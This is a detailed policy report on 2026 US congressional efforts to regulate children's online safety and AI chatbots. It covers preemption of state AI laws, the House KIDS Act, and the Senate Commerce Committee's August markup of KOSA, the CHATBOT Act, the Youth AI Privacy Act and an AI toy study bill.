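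The Daily Signal's opinion article *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) described the talks as heading towards the first, narrower kind of preemption. The alternative, field preemption, largely closes a whole subject to the states. According to the article, Congress had traditionally reserved field preemption for heavily regulated matters such as airline safety, and using it for AI would require a far more comprehensive federal law.

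The White House was at least considering something broader. In the second week of June, its staff briefed four advocacy groups: the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. Kratsios attended, along with an adviser to the chief of staff, the first lady's policy director, and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council.

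People familiar with the meeting told Mitchell that the officials presented five points. One was about KOSA, two were about state laws and two were about app stores and app developers. The points on state laws would override:

- state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act
- all state protections for children on social media, including age verification and parental consent rules
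- states' own versions of the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill on companion chatbots

A White House official said that the meeting was preliminary and produced no agreement, and that the White House had no position on the proposals. The proposals may have been one faction's opening offer.

Even so, "state AI laws" was a misleading name for what the list covered, because a rule that Instagram must get a parent's consent has little to do with AI. The third item did concern AI, but the package as Mitchell described it contained no rules for companion chatbots, and advocates were still trying to get the GUARD Act added. If Congress had accepted the whole list, a state could have lost its ban on companion chatbots for minors without any federal chatbot rule replacing it.

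*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Blackburn's package would block state AI laws for three years. This seems to be a mistake. The Axios report that Stan relied on gives no period for Blackburn's package and attributes the three years to a House proposal.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that proposal on 4 June, four days before news of the White House talks. The 269-page discussion draft is called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but leave alone state laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

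Trahan's office listed some of the laws affected. California would lose part of a law on watermarking AI-generated content and its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Safety laws for the most advanced models in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft doesn't distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it, but Trahan's office said state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

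Those standards would apply to developers of advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for assessing whether its models posed a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to cover the theft of models, serious safety incidents and the possibility of a model evading human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

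This draft and Blackburn's package would therefore have overridden mostly different laws, and a company that wanted relief from both sets would have needed both proposals. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, would probably have survived the Obernolte-Trahan draft because it regulates a product that people use. The state's law on catastrophic risk would probably have survived Blackburn's package if she limited preemption to the subjects of its bills, since KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and the app store bill do not address that risk.

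Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal standards a maximum rather than a minimum. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios took the White House's talks with Blackburn as a sign that the draft was unlikely to be the main AI bill of this Congress.

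### Objections to the trade

Some children's safety groups, which had been expected to support the package, withheld their endorsements until they could read the text. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that the wording on preemption would "make or break the deal". He was willing to let Congress override some state laws, but only to the extent that the new federal protections replaced them. He said some White House officials wanted much broader preemption, and that his group would oppose the bill if it included that.

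Cochrane's test is good because it does not depend on whether a person likes preemption in general. A package that replaced state app store rules with a federal one would pass, but the broadest version of the White House's list would fail for the reason already given about companion chatbots.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argued that the Senate package would not justify preempting state AI laws. A forum post, *Senate Commerce will markup Blackburn's package of AI and kids safety bills*, recommended CDT's analysis to opponents of the package. CDT didn't share the children's groups' enthusiasm for the federal children's safety rules offered in exchange. Before Cruz's committee voted in August, CDT sent the senators a letter calling for strong privacy protections and free expression for adults and children, according to CADE's *Center for Democracy &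 Technology urges Senators to rethink approach* (2026).

CDT's conclusion seems right, at least for a broad version of the deal. State AI laws cover hiring software, insurance decisions, political deepfakes and many other subjects that KOSA doesn't address. The objection is weaker against a version limited to the subjects of the federal bills, since that would leave hiring laws in place, but AI companies would have had much less reason to want it.

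**Free speech groups** objected mainly to age checks. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wanted relief from state AI rules but said winning it this way would be "a Pyrrhic victory, paid for with Americans' freedom to speak online". The R Street Institute had defended Cruz's compromise with Blackburn in 2025 but called this trade a bad deal because companies would accept "unconstitutional, privacy-invading bills" in exchange for preemption that would probably be partial. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) also opposed combining the subjects, although ITIF regretted that Congress had dropped the ten-year moratorium.

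So the trade was losing support among people who agreed with the White House about state AI laws. Supporters could reply that age checks are popular. The American Principles Project, which campaigns for these rules, commissioned a poll in which 83 percent of Americans favoured age verification by app stores and 81 percent favoured it for pornography sites. The group's position is a reason for some caution about the exact figures, though the majorities are large. But a federal judge had already found that a Texas app store law similar to the federal bill probably violated the First Amendment.

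The objections from children's groups and free speech groups were hard to satisfy together. Children's groups wanted Blackburn to add the GUARD Act and the SCREEN Act, which requires pornography sites to verify ages. Each addition would have strengthened the federal children's safety rules by Cochrane's test, but it would also have given free speech groups another age check to oppose.

Democrats appear to have had no part in the talks, though the package would need at least seven of their votes in the Senate. Blumenthal, who sponsors KOSA with Blackburn, said that "preemption should not be a part of it, period", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). He feared that the White House would form "an alliance with big tech". Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, saw no need to tie children's safety "to bad AI policy".

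This was a serious problem for the package, which relied on KOSA's popularity to help pass preemption. KOSA already had more than enough cosponsors to overcome a filibuster, but many were Democrats, and if they followed Blumenthal, the bill would lose votes it already had. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, told Politico that he wanted to do something on AI but saw little room in the calendar. Thune, a Republican, warned that many senators were worried about trampling on states' rights.

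The White House was divided over how many state laws to override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*. Blackburn said it had "signaled its support for the duty of care", which would have been a considerable concession because the White House had warned against open-ended liability in its March framework. But the administration would not say publicly whether it supported any of the individual bills. Both sides were therefore asking others to support an exchange without saying exactly what they would give up. A mother whose child died by suicide after using social media told Mitchell it was "devastating" that the White House had not included parents like her in the conversations.

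### The House passes a revised KIDS Act

While Blackburn was negotiating, the House produced a children's package without the trade over state AI laws. On 26 May, a bipartisan coalition of 44 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the March version of the KIDS Act, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act, H.R. 7757, Calls for Stronger Online Protections* (2026). *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, repeated the earlier complaint about state laws, saying that a federal law should set "a floor, not a ceiling" and that the bill threatened state rules on chatbots.

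In June, staff for Guthrie and Pallone, the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, began their first serious talks on the bill since negotiations broke down before the March vote. They announced an agreement on 22 June. Whitford (2026), in *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, 'knowledge'*, thought Republicans had made substantial concessions, and the text supports this.

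The largest concession was on state laws. The March bill barred states from regulating some subjects, such as parental controls in games, even with stricter rules. The June version overrides a state law only if it conflicts with the bill, and expressly preserves state laws that provide "greater protection to minors", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). In the report's gaming example, a state could probably let parents impose controls beyond the federal ones, but it could not forbid game companies to limit spending, because the federal bill requires them to offer such limits.

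The new sentence about greater protection removes most of the earlier doubt about California's SB 243. A company could still argue that Congress had chosen a hotline number over California's suicide protocol, but it would have to explain why a stricter protocol did not count as greater protection.

Republicans also conceded on what a company has to know about a user's age. The revised bill's provisions on KOSA, games, chatbots and children's privacy apply if the company "should have known" that a user was a minor. In the earlier example of the 14-year-old with a false birth year, the FTC would now have to show only that a reasonably diligent company would have realized the user was a minor, not that the company had deliberately ignored the signs. The harder test still applies to the ban on market research on minors and to new disclosure rules for data brokers, the companies that trade in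 personal information.

The revised bill also added a version of COPPA 2.0, which the committee had left out in March, but it still had no duty of care. It combined 14 proposals in all, according to White's *US House passes the KIDS Act*.

The new knowledge test was a victory for children's advocates and a defeat for privacy groups. The bill says that its KOSA section does not require age verification, but EFF's *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026) argued that a disclaimer "doesn't magically eliminate legal risk". If courts can later decide that a website should have known a user was 16, its lawyers may tell it to check everyone first. This is a fair prediction for small companies that can't afford a lawsuit. A large platform that already estimates its users' ages for advertising may not need to ask for many more documents, though it would have to act on those estimates.

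On 29 June the House passed the bill by 267 votes to 117. Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 588* (2026) records this as a vote to suspend the rules, a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. With 384 members voting, the bill needed 256 votes, 11 fewer than it received.

Many Democrats who voted yes were unenthusiastic. Lieu called the package "a good first step" in Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), and Bill Foster of Illinois said members have to vote for imperfect things "all the time in this business". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York voted no, partly because her state's attorney general had signed the May letter. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, opposed it as a "dangerous" anti-privacy bill.

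Cantwell and Blumenthal had urged the House to reject the bill. Cantwell told reporters that its language on state laws would have prevented the California cases against social media companies. Pallone replied that he had written it so that states could pass and enforce stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. The bill's text supports Pallone on this point, because it preserves state tort and product liability law as well as stricter protections for minors.

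The senators had a stronger complaint about the missing duty of care. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) called the bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". Blumenthal also worried that lobbyists would exploit the name KOSA, which two very different bills shared. The missing duty may make less difference in court than it seems. Jenna Leventoff of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the House's requirement for reasonable policies could operate "very much" like the Senate's duty, although it would probably lead platforms to remove much less information.

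The vote made it harder for the White House to win support for its bargain. The House had passed chatbot rules and new privacy protections for children without overriding state AI laws in general, and Democrats who wanted a children's bill could now point to that one. Two senators on the Judiciary Committee, its chairman, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, were also pursuing measures that did not depend on Blackburn's deal. They filed amendments to the annual defence bill that included provisions on sexually explicit deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

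### Cruz's position in June and July

Cruz missed his mid-June target for the markup he had promised bereaved parents. In June he told Politico that the markup was for "legislation that has a real chance of passing into law", and that he would choose the bills after reviewing where the parties could agree, as Duball later reported.

On 25 June Cruz spoke on the Senate floor in favour of KOSA and COPPA 2.0, but Blumenthal said the next day that he was worried House members might persuade Cruz to adopt their version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act*. Cantwell said that "nobody on the committee knows what Sen. Cruz is proposing", and doubted that even its Republicans did. Punchbowl News had reported that he was working on his own package combining children's bills with preemption, according to The Nexus of Privacy. If so, there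 were briefly two such Republican packages.

On 20 July Trump met Cruz and Blackburn in the Oval Office to discuss Blackburn's package, but did not endorse it. Politico's anonymous sources said Cruz doubted the package could pass the Senate. Blackburn said afterwards that Trump had invited them to discuss "the best path forward for my legislative package", and that she wanted to get it "across the finish line before the end of the year".

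A day later Cruz sounded much more supportive. He said that if Blackburn introduced the bill, he intended to hold a markup and "would expect to support it". NAMIC (2026) described this as a pivot. The two positions are compatible, because a chairman can bring up a bill in committee while doubting that it has 60 votes on the floor. But together they don't fit well with his statement in June that he wanted the markup to concentrate on bills that could become law.

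His offer also committed him to little, because it depended on Blackburn introducing a bill, and she was still waiting for the president's approval. Duball thought Cruz would probably need that approval too before he could confidently put the package to a vote. By then the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year.

Cruz was reportedly aiming for a markup on 29 July, but the committee had not formally scheduled one. On 25 July he appeared in Ankeny, Iowa, with Representative Ashley Hinson, who was running for the Senate, and talked to parents about a different bill. He called it "chatbot KOSMA", after the Kids Off Social Media Act, but his description evidently matched his CHATBOT Act. States Newsroom's *Sen. Ted Cruz calls for regulating kids' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that he also discussed the AI race with China, but does not report any comments from him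 on Blackburn's package.

Two days later, NAMIC told its members that the timetable could slip, possibly to September, partly because the committee was also busy with college athletes' rights to their names and images. The committee did not hold a markup on the 29th.

There is no sign that Blackburn introduced the package. When the committee did meet, on 5 August, it approved four separate proposals, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. By September, a bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a different bill, which was the AI bill most likely to pass that year, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

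## What the Senate Commerce Committee approved on 5 August 2026

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved four children's online safety bills by voice vote: KOSA, Cruz's CHATBOT Act, a privacy bill for minors who use chatbots, and a bill to study AI toys. None of them contained the broad override of state AI laws that the White House had sought over the summer.

The committee voted on all four bills in one sitting, and three of them dealt with AI, so they were a package in the loose sense. The vote came about twelve weeks after the latest possible end of Cruz's six-week window. The package left out COPPA 2.0 and the Kids Off Social Media Act, which were both on the list Cruz had given bereaved parents in May. Those omissions mattered less because the Senate had already passed a version of COPPA 2.0 and the committee had already approved the Kids Off Social Media Act.

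### The vote on pornography sites

A fifth bill, the SCREEN Act, would make pornography sites check users' ages and block minors. The committee voted 15 to 13 for it, along party lines, but could not send it to the full Senate. The committee said in a statement that the bill needs another vote "to comport with Senate rules on in-person attendance".

Those rules require a majority of the committee's members to be in the room and a majority of the senators in the room to vote for the bill. An absent senator can vote by proxy, through a colleague, but proxy votes don't count toward either majority.

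The vote count suggests that the committee failed to meet the other condition, although reporters said it lacked a quorum, the minimum number of members who must attend. *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026) reports four proxy votes. The committee has 28 members, so 24 would have voted in person, well above the 15 needed for a quorum. But if Republicans cast all four proxies, only 11 senators in the room voted yes and 13 voted no. Cruz could solve this by holding the vote again when at least 14 Republicans attend.

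The bill's scope was also in dispute. Cruz said that the House had passed a similar bill and that the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law. Before the markup, India McKinney of EFF argued in CyberScoop's *Senate set to debate package of bills* that the SCREEN Act went further than state laws because it covered nearly any service hosting "even a single piece of sexually explicit content". On that reading, Netflix and Reddit might have to check ages. The Texas law applies only to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, so the Supreme Court's decision would offer less support for a bill as broad as McKinney described. The committee voted on a substitute by John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Cantwell said she could not support the bill "as written today".

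### KOSA after Blackburn's substitute

Blackburn's substitute left KOSA's duty of care and list of harms largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. The substitute also kept the 2025 version's test for whether a company knows that a user is a minor.

Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Cantwell told the committee about young people in Washington state who died of fentanyl poisoning after getting pills through dealers on Snapchat. If an app recommended a dealer's account to a 16-year-old because they had friends in common, KOSA would require the company to take reasonable care over the feature that made the recommendation. The House's KIDS Act also covers drug sales, but it would instead require the company to have reasonable policies for dealing with them. The House bill's list of harms would not cover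 recommendations of accounts that promote extreme dieting.

The approved version would require the FTC to publish guidance, with examples, on when a company counts as knowing a user's age. This should help smaller companies, for which the legal test is vague. Platforms would have to answer reports of harm to minors within 10 days, or within 21 days if they average fewer than 10 million users a month.

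The substitute does not appear to extend KOSA to standalone AI chatbots. The bill still covers social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming. Its duty of care applies to any design feature of a covered platform, so KOSA might cover a chatbot built into a social media app. The CHATBOT Act as introduced probably would not cover such a chatbot.

There is also no sign that Blackburn used the substitute to add the preemption she had been negotiating with the White House. The 2025 version of KOSA lets states give minors greater protection. In February, 40 state attorneys general told Congress that this version addressed their concerns about preemption, in a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2026). AASA, which represents school superintendents, reported in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2026) that preemption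 "was not part of today's package". It added that Meta had said it would not oppose KOSA if the bill included preemption, so Meta's change of position in June looks conditional. The day before the markup, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon wrote to the committee to oppose KOSA and both chatbot bills.

#### Objections to KOSA

Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, did not block the voice vote, but his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) repeated his fear that officials could use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people. He was more worried than before because he believed the FTC was already targeting transgender children. In the 2025 version, only the FTC can enforce the duty of care, so the agency Markey distrusts would choose which platforms to pursue. The sponsors answer this fear with the clause barring enforcement based on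 viewpoint.

David Inserra of the Cato Institute objected that the bill would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, proposed an amendment that would have required social media companies to report to the FTC each year on how much public service advertising they provide for mental health resources. He withdrew it after committee leaders told him they wanted a clean version of KOSA, but he hoped to include it in a broader package later.

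Blackburn said the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, which she called "toothless".

### The CHATBOT Act's new duties on suicide and obscene material

When Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act in April, it relied almost entirely on parental consent and settings. The substitute he offered with Schatz and Curtis keeps family accounts, consent for teens and protective defaults. It also adds duties that do not depend on what parents choose. According to Cruz's remarks at the markup, AI companies would have to:

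- make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from presenting obscene material to minors
- make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from "facilitating suicidal ideation" in minors
- refer suicidal children and teens to crisis resources
- notify the parents, if the child or teen is connected to a family account

The last of these corrects one of the bill's worst omissions, since the April text did not require an alert to parents when a child wrote about suicide.

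If a parent consented only to an ordinary account for a 16-year-old, the company would have to refer the child to a crisis line but would not have to alert the parent. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine many such referrals, so the referral alone might add very little. To get the alert, the parent would have to choose a family account, which under the April text comes with a full record of the child's conversations. Cruz's description also includes no exception for a child who is suicidal because of a parent.

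The duty to make reasonable efforts could matter more than the alert. It resembles a duty of care, but it covers only two kinds of harm instead of KOSA's long list. The April bill gave regulators no way to challenge OpenAI's alleged removal of the feature that ended conversations about self-harm. Under the new version, the FTC could ask whether a company making reasonable efforts would have removed it.

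The scope of the duty depends on its wording, which the committee described in two ways. Cruz spoke of facilitating suicidal ideation, while the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* refers to "materially assisting suicide". Both versions cover a chatbot that gives a boy practical help with a suicide attempt, but a chatbot that agrees with a lonely girl that nobody would miss her may be facilitating suicidal ideation without materially assisting suicide.

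"Obscene" also has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use. Courts apply it to material that appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex, is patently offensive and has no serious value. Much of what parents would not want a chatbot to write to a 14-year-old does not meet that test. This narrow meaning should make the duty easier to defend against a free speech challenge, but it probably leaves out some of the sexual role-play that Hawley's GUARD Act would make a crime.

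The committee also adopted two amendments from Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, after modifying both. Its published results list them only as Kim 1 and Kim 2, and neither Cruz's remarks nor the committee's summary of the bill explains what they changed.

### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Unlike Cruz's bill, Markey's gives parents few choices and bans most of the features outright. The committee worked from his substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), which covers any chatbot that adapts its responses to the user and simulates interaction with a person. It does not exempt chatbots that are only a small part of an app. A company that knows a user is under 18 must tell the user that the chatbot is not human and that its content comes from AI. This notice must appear at the start of each conversation, and again when the user returns to one after a 24-hour gap.

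For such users, the bill forbids:

- rewards or badges for frequent or lengthy use
- notifications, apart from the required notice
- messages that the user did not prompt
- typing bubbles and other signals that imitate a human being
- advertising, and paid endorsements presented as ordinary advice
- classifying the user's personality and behaviour
- training AI models on the user's personal data, except to find or reduce risks of harm

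Markey's bill would therefore prohibit both the badges and the running-shoe advertisement that Cruz's April text allowed. A chatbot could still recommend shoes if the seller's money had not influenced the recommendation.

The bill also protects employees who report violations. It authorizes $50 million a year from 2027 to 2030 for research on how technology affects children, and adds chatbots to the subjects of that research. The research could be valuable because so much of the current evidence comes from lawsuits, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. National health surveys would also have to include questions about chatbot use.

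#### How long a chatbot may remember a child

The most disputed part of the bill limits a chatbot's memory. A chatbot may use a minor's personal data in its replies only if it collected the data during the current session. A session ends 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever comes first. The chatbot can't extend the session by sending a message.

If a 14-year-old practises Spanish with a chatbot every day at four o'clock, her session will have ended by the next afternoon, so the chatbot can't use its record of which verbs she gets wrong. If she also talks to it at breakfast and bedtime, the gaps stay under 12 hours and the session continues, but it must still end after three days. She can keep using the chatbot as much as she likes, because the limit applies only to its memory.

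Under the substitute, a parent can choose a longer session of up to 30 days, though Casper described 30 days as the default. The company must first explain the risks, and it can't make this choice a condition of using the chatbot. The bill Markey introduced in March would have left the FTC to set the limits.

Cruz argued that parents should be able to let chatbot memory last longer than 30 days because it makes chatbots more useful for activities such as learning a language. Cantwell replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children. Markey opposed an amendment to remove the 30-day maximum, which he called "a reasonable guardrail against effectively having a permanent memory for minors".

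Cruz's example is a good one, because learning Spanish takes longer than 30 days. But Markey was right that the same memory could hold a year of a teenager's secrets. The substitute treats both a list of difficult verbs and a confession about self-harm as personal data. An exception for schoolwork would have answered much of Cruz's objection without giving companion chatbots a permanent memory.

The memory limit also has no exception for safety. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday night that he wants to die, the company may keep his message to address the risk, but the chatbot is not allowed to use it when he returns on Tuesday night. This seems to be an oversight that one sentence could correct.

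#### The Cruz, Budd and Lummis amendments

The committee amended Markey's substitute four more times. It adopted one amendment from Cruz, after modifying it, one from Ted Budd of North Carolina and two from Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, all Republicans. The published results again list only names and numbers.

The most important known change was to parents' right to sue. Markey's substitute let them seek compensation, as well as punitive damages meant to punish the company. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reported that senators removed this right at the markup and weakened other provisions. EPIC, a privacy group that had endorsed the bill, still welcomed the vote. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the approved version.

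It is unclear whether the 30-day maximum survived. Casper reported that the committee preserved it by adopting the substitute, but the committee then adopted Cruz's amendment in modified form. The argument between Cruz and Markey suggests that this was the amendment about memory. The modified version may have kept some maximum, because Markey celebrated the vote as "a huge step forward" for children's privacy, which would be a little surprising if the limit had been removed entirely.

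#### Conflicts with the CHATBOT Act

Congress would need to reconcile the two chatbot bills before passing both. Cruz's bill, at least as introduced, requires companies to show parents a full record of a child's conversations. Markey's substitute lets companies handle what a minor types for only three purposes: producing replies, identifying risks of harm and addressing those risks. Showing parents routine conversations, such as homework questions, does not clearly serve any of these purposes.

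Markey's ban on classifying a minor's behaviour raises a similar problem. Under Cruz's bill, companies are expected to recognize when a teenager is suicidal. Doing so arguably means classifying the teenager's behaviour, and the ban has no exception for safety. A company could respond that it was assessing a message, not its writer, but it should not have to rely on that distinction when a child is in danger.

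### The AI toy bill

The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Democrat Tammy Duckworth of Illinois and Republican Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, is the mildest of the four. It orders a study and a plan for toys that contain an open-ended AI chatbot, but sets no rules for toy makers. A doll that plays recorded phrases would not count.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, would have to start the study within six months of the bill becoming law. They would examine physical, mental, emotional and social harm to children at different ages, what children learn from the toys, and whether parents use the controls. The study would also cover how companies market the toys and what the companies may do with children's personal information.

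Within two years, the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates toys, would send Congress a joint plan. It would recommend laws, standards and any labels needed to tell buyers that a toy contains a chatbot. But the bill sets no deadline for the study, so the agencies might have to write the plan without its results. An 18-month deadline for the study would solve this.

*Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026), from Senator Duckworth's office, states that chatbot toys "currently are not subject to any child-safety testing". This is too broad, since a stuffed animal with a chatbot inside must still meet the ordinary rules on choking hazards and toxic materials. Duckworth was more accurate at the markup, where she said the existing rules mainly address physical dangers and do not adequately account for emotional or social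 harm.

A House bill in the current U.S. Congress would go much further and ban the manufacture, import and sale of children's toys containing AI chatbots from 180 days after it became law. A study would leave the toys on sale for years even if they are as harmful as their critics fear, while a ban would remove them before anyone had measured the harm, along with any that help children learn. Congress could also set temporary rules during the study, and Markey's bill might have this effect without mentioning toys.

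### The four bills compared

In the table, "as introduced" marks provisions from the original bills that the committee's amendments may have changed. Most of KOSA, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would take effect 18 months after becoming law. Markey's and Duckworth's substitutes set no start date, so they would take effect as soon as they became law, although companies would need time to rebuild a chatbot's memory.

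| | KOSA | CHATBOT Act | Youth AI Privacy Act | AI toy bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Products covered** | Social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming | Services whose primary function is an open-ended AI chatbot (as introduced) | Chatbots that adapt to the user and simulate interaction with a person | Toys with an open-ended AI chatbot |
| **Main duties** | Reasonable care over design features; safeguards and parental tools | Family accounts, parental consent and protective defaults; reasonable efforts on obscenity and suicide | Limits on memory; no advertising, rewards or unprompted messages | None for companies; a study and an action plan |
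| **Ages protected** | Under 17 | Under 18, with stricter rules under 13 | Under 18 | Toys for children aged 12 and under |
| **Knowledge of age** | Actual, or fairly implied by the circumstances | Same as KOSA (as introduced) | Same as KOSA | Not applicable |
| **Enforcer** | FTC; states, except for the duty of care (as introduced) | FTC; states for family accounts and consent (as introduced) | FTC and states; senators removed parents' right to sue | None |
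| **Start date** | Mostly 18 months after becoming law (as introduced) | One year after becoming law (as introduced) | On becoming law | On becoming law; study starts within six months, plan due within two years |
| **State laws** | States can protect minors more (as introduced) | Overrides conflicting laws; states can give children under 13 greater protection (as introduced) | Keeps state laws that are at least as protective | No effect |

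### A talking bear for a six-year-old

Suppose a company sells an internet-connected stuffed bear for children aged four to eight. The bear listens to a six-year-old girl and answers with an AI chatbot. It has her name because her mother entered it in an app. When she has not played with it for a day, it calls out that it misses her.

The AI toy bill would have the National Academies study products like the bear, but it would not require the bear's maker to change anything.

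The Youth AI Privacy Act would cover the bear, because its definition of a chatbot includes one that uses audio, and a company selling a bear for four- to eight-year-olds could hardly deny knowing that a child was using it. The bear could not call out to the girl unless she had spoken first. It could not reward her for playing every day or recommend another toy because the company sells it. It could not use the name her mother had entered before the session began. If the girl told it her name at breakfast and did not speak to it again that day, it would have to forget the name by the next morning, unless her mother had chosen a longer memory.

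The bear would also have to tell the girl, in words a child can understand, that it is not human and that AI generates its answers. She probably already knows that it is not human, and few six-year-olds know what AI is. A six-year-old is more likely to believe that the bear is alive and loves her, which the notice does not directly address.

The CHATBOT Act is harder to apply. Under the April definition, the bear itself would not count, but the online service that produces its answers might. If so, the girl would need a family account, and her mother could limit playtime and read the conversations. The maker might argue that its product mainly teaches and is therefore exempt.

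KOSA would probably not apply, because the bear fits none of the bill's categories. If the maker later let children send each other messages through their bears, the bear might count as a messaging app.

### What the committee left out

The approved bills did little for either side of the wider argument about AI. Before the markup, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on AI Markup* (2026) asked the committee for a single national standard and for enforcement by public agencies instead of private lawsuits. Senators removed the provision allowing private lawsuits from Markey's bill but did not give businesses a single standard. A family in California could therefore still sue under the state's companion chatbot law.

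According to Liu, the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner organizations complained that the bills set no enforceable federal rules on AI transparency, discrimination, or the use of personal data from people of all ages. For example, the four bills would not help a 40-year-old whom a hiring program unfairly rejects.

Cruz said the committee would next seek votes in the full Senate and continue to negotiate with the House. AASA reported that he was also interested in another committee session in September on legislation closer to the House's broader KIDS Act.

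## What happened to the bills from September to December 2026

There is no sign that the full Senate had passed any of the committee's four bills by 6 December, or that either chamber had accepted the other's children's bills.

| Bill | Last major step | Date in 2026 | Still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KOSA** | Senator Rand Paul blocked a request to pass it by unanimous consent | 30 September | Senate and House votes |
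| **CHATBOT Act** | Senate Commerce Committee approved it | 5 August | Senate and House votes |
| **Youth AI Privacy Act** | Senate Commerce Committee approved it | 5 August | Senate and House votes |
| **AI toy bill** | Senate Commerce Committee approved it | 5 August | Senate and House votes |
| **COPPA 2.0** | Senate passed it | March | House vote; the House put its own version in the KIDS Act |
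| **GUARD Act** | Senate placed it on its calendar | 11 May | Senate and House votes |
| **KIDS Act** | House passed it | 29 June | Senate vote |
| **NO FAKES Act** | Cruz blocked a request to pass it by unanimous consent | 30 September | Senate and House votes |

The U.S. Senate put the GUARD Act on its calendar less than two weeks after the Judiciary Committee's unanimous vote. This made the bill eligible for a floor vote but didn't set a date for one, and it did not get one quickly.

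### Three blocked bills in two days

By September, senators working on AI had turned much of their attention to the most advanced models. A bipartisan group was negotiating a safety bill for those models. On 29 September, supporters of a Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board tried to pass it by unanimous consent, and Cruz blocked it.

This shift mattered for the children's bills because it gave preemption another possible route. A bill on advanced models could replace state laws on the same subject with federal rules, as the Obernolte-Trahan draft would, without involving KOSA. The children's bills would then no longer be tied to preemption, which was unpopular, but the White House would have less reason to accept a duty of care it had never much liked.

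On 30 September, the Senate's last day in Washington before the midterm elections, Blackburn asked for unanimous consent to pass the NO FAKES Act, her bill on digital imitations of people's voices and appearances. Cruz objected. He argued that the bill wasn't ready, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on a Politico report. He was concerned that it might apply to satire from sites like The Onion, or to AI-generated images and videos like those Trump often shares.

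Blackburn replied that the bill was no threat to free speech and would help stop online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. That is a good argument when a criminal clones a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money, but it doesn't address Cruz's examples, where nobody is defrauded and the dispute is over whether a realistic fake counts as parody.

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who co-sponsors the NO FAKES Act, said it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", with hearings and markups behind it. It had been on the Senate calendar since 24 June, according to *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a page by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade association. Under the bill, a licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than 10 years while the person is alive, so an actor could not sign away her voice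 for life in one contract.

Cruz had voted for the NO FAKES Act in the Judiciary Committee that summer, but senators often support a bill in committee while expecting changes before the final vote, as he had done with the GUARD Act in April. He told Blackburn he was "happy to work with" her. He also pointed out that the only major AI bill to become law in this Congress was his own Take It Down Act. That law covers only intimate images, while the NO FAKES Act would also cover fake advertisements.

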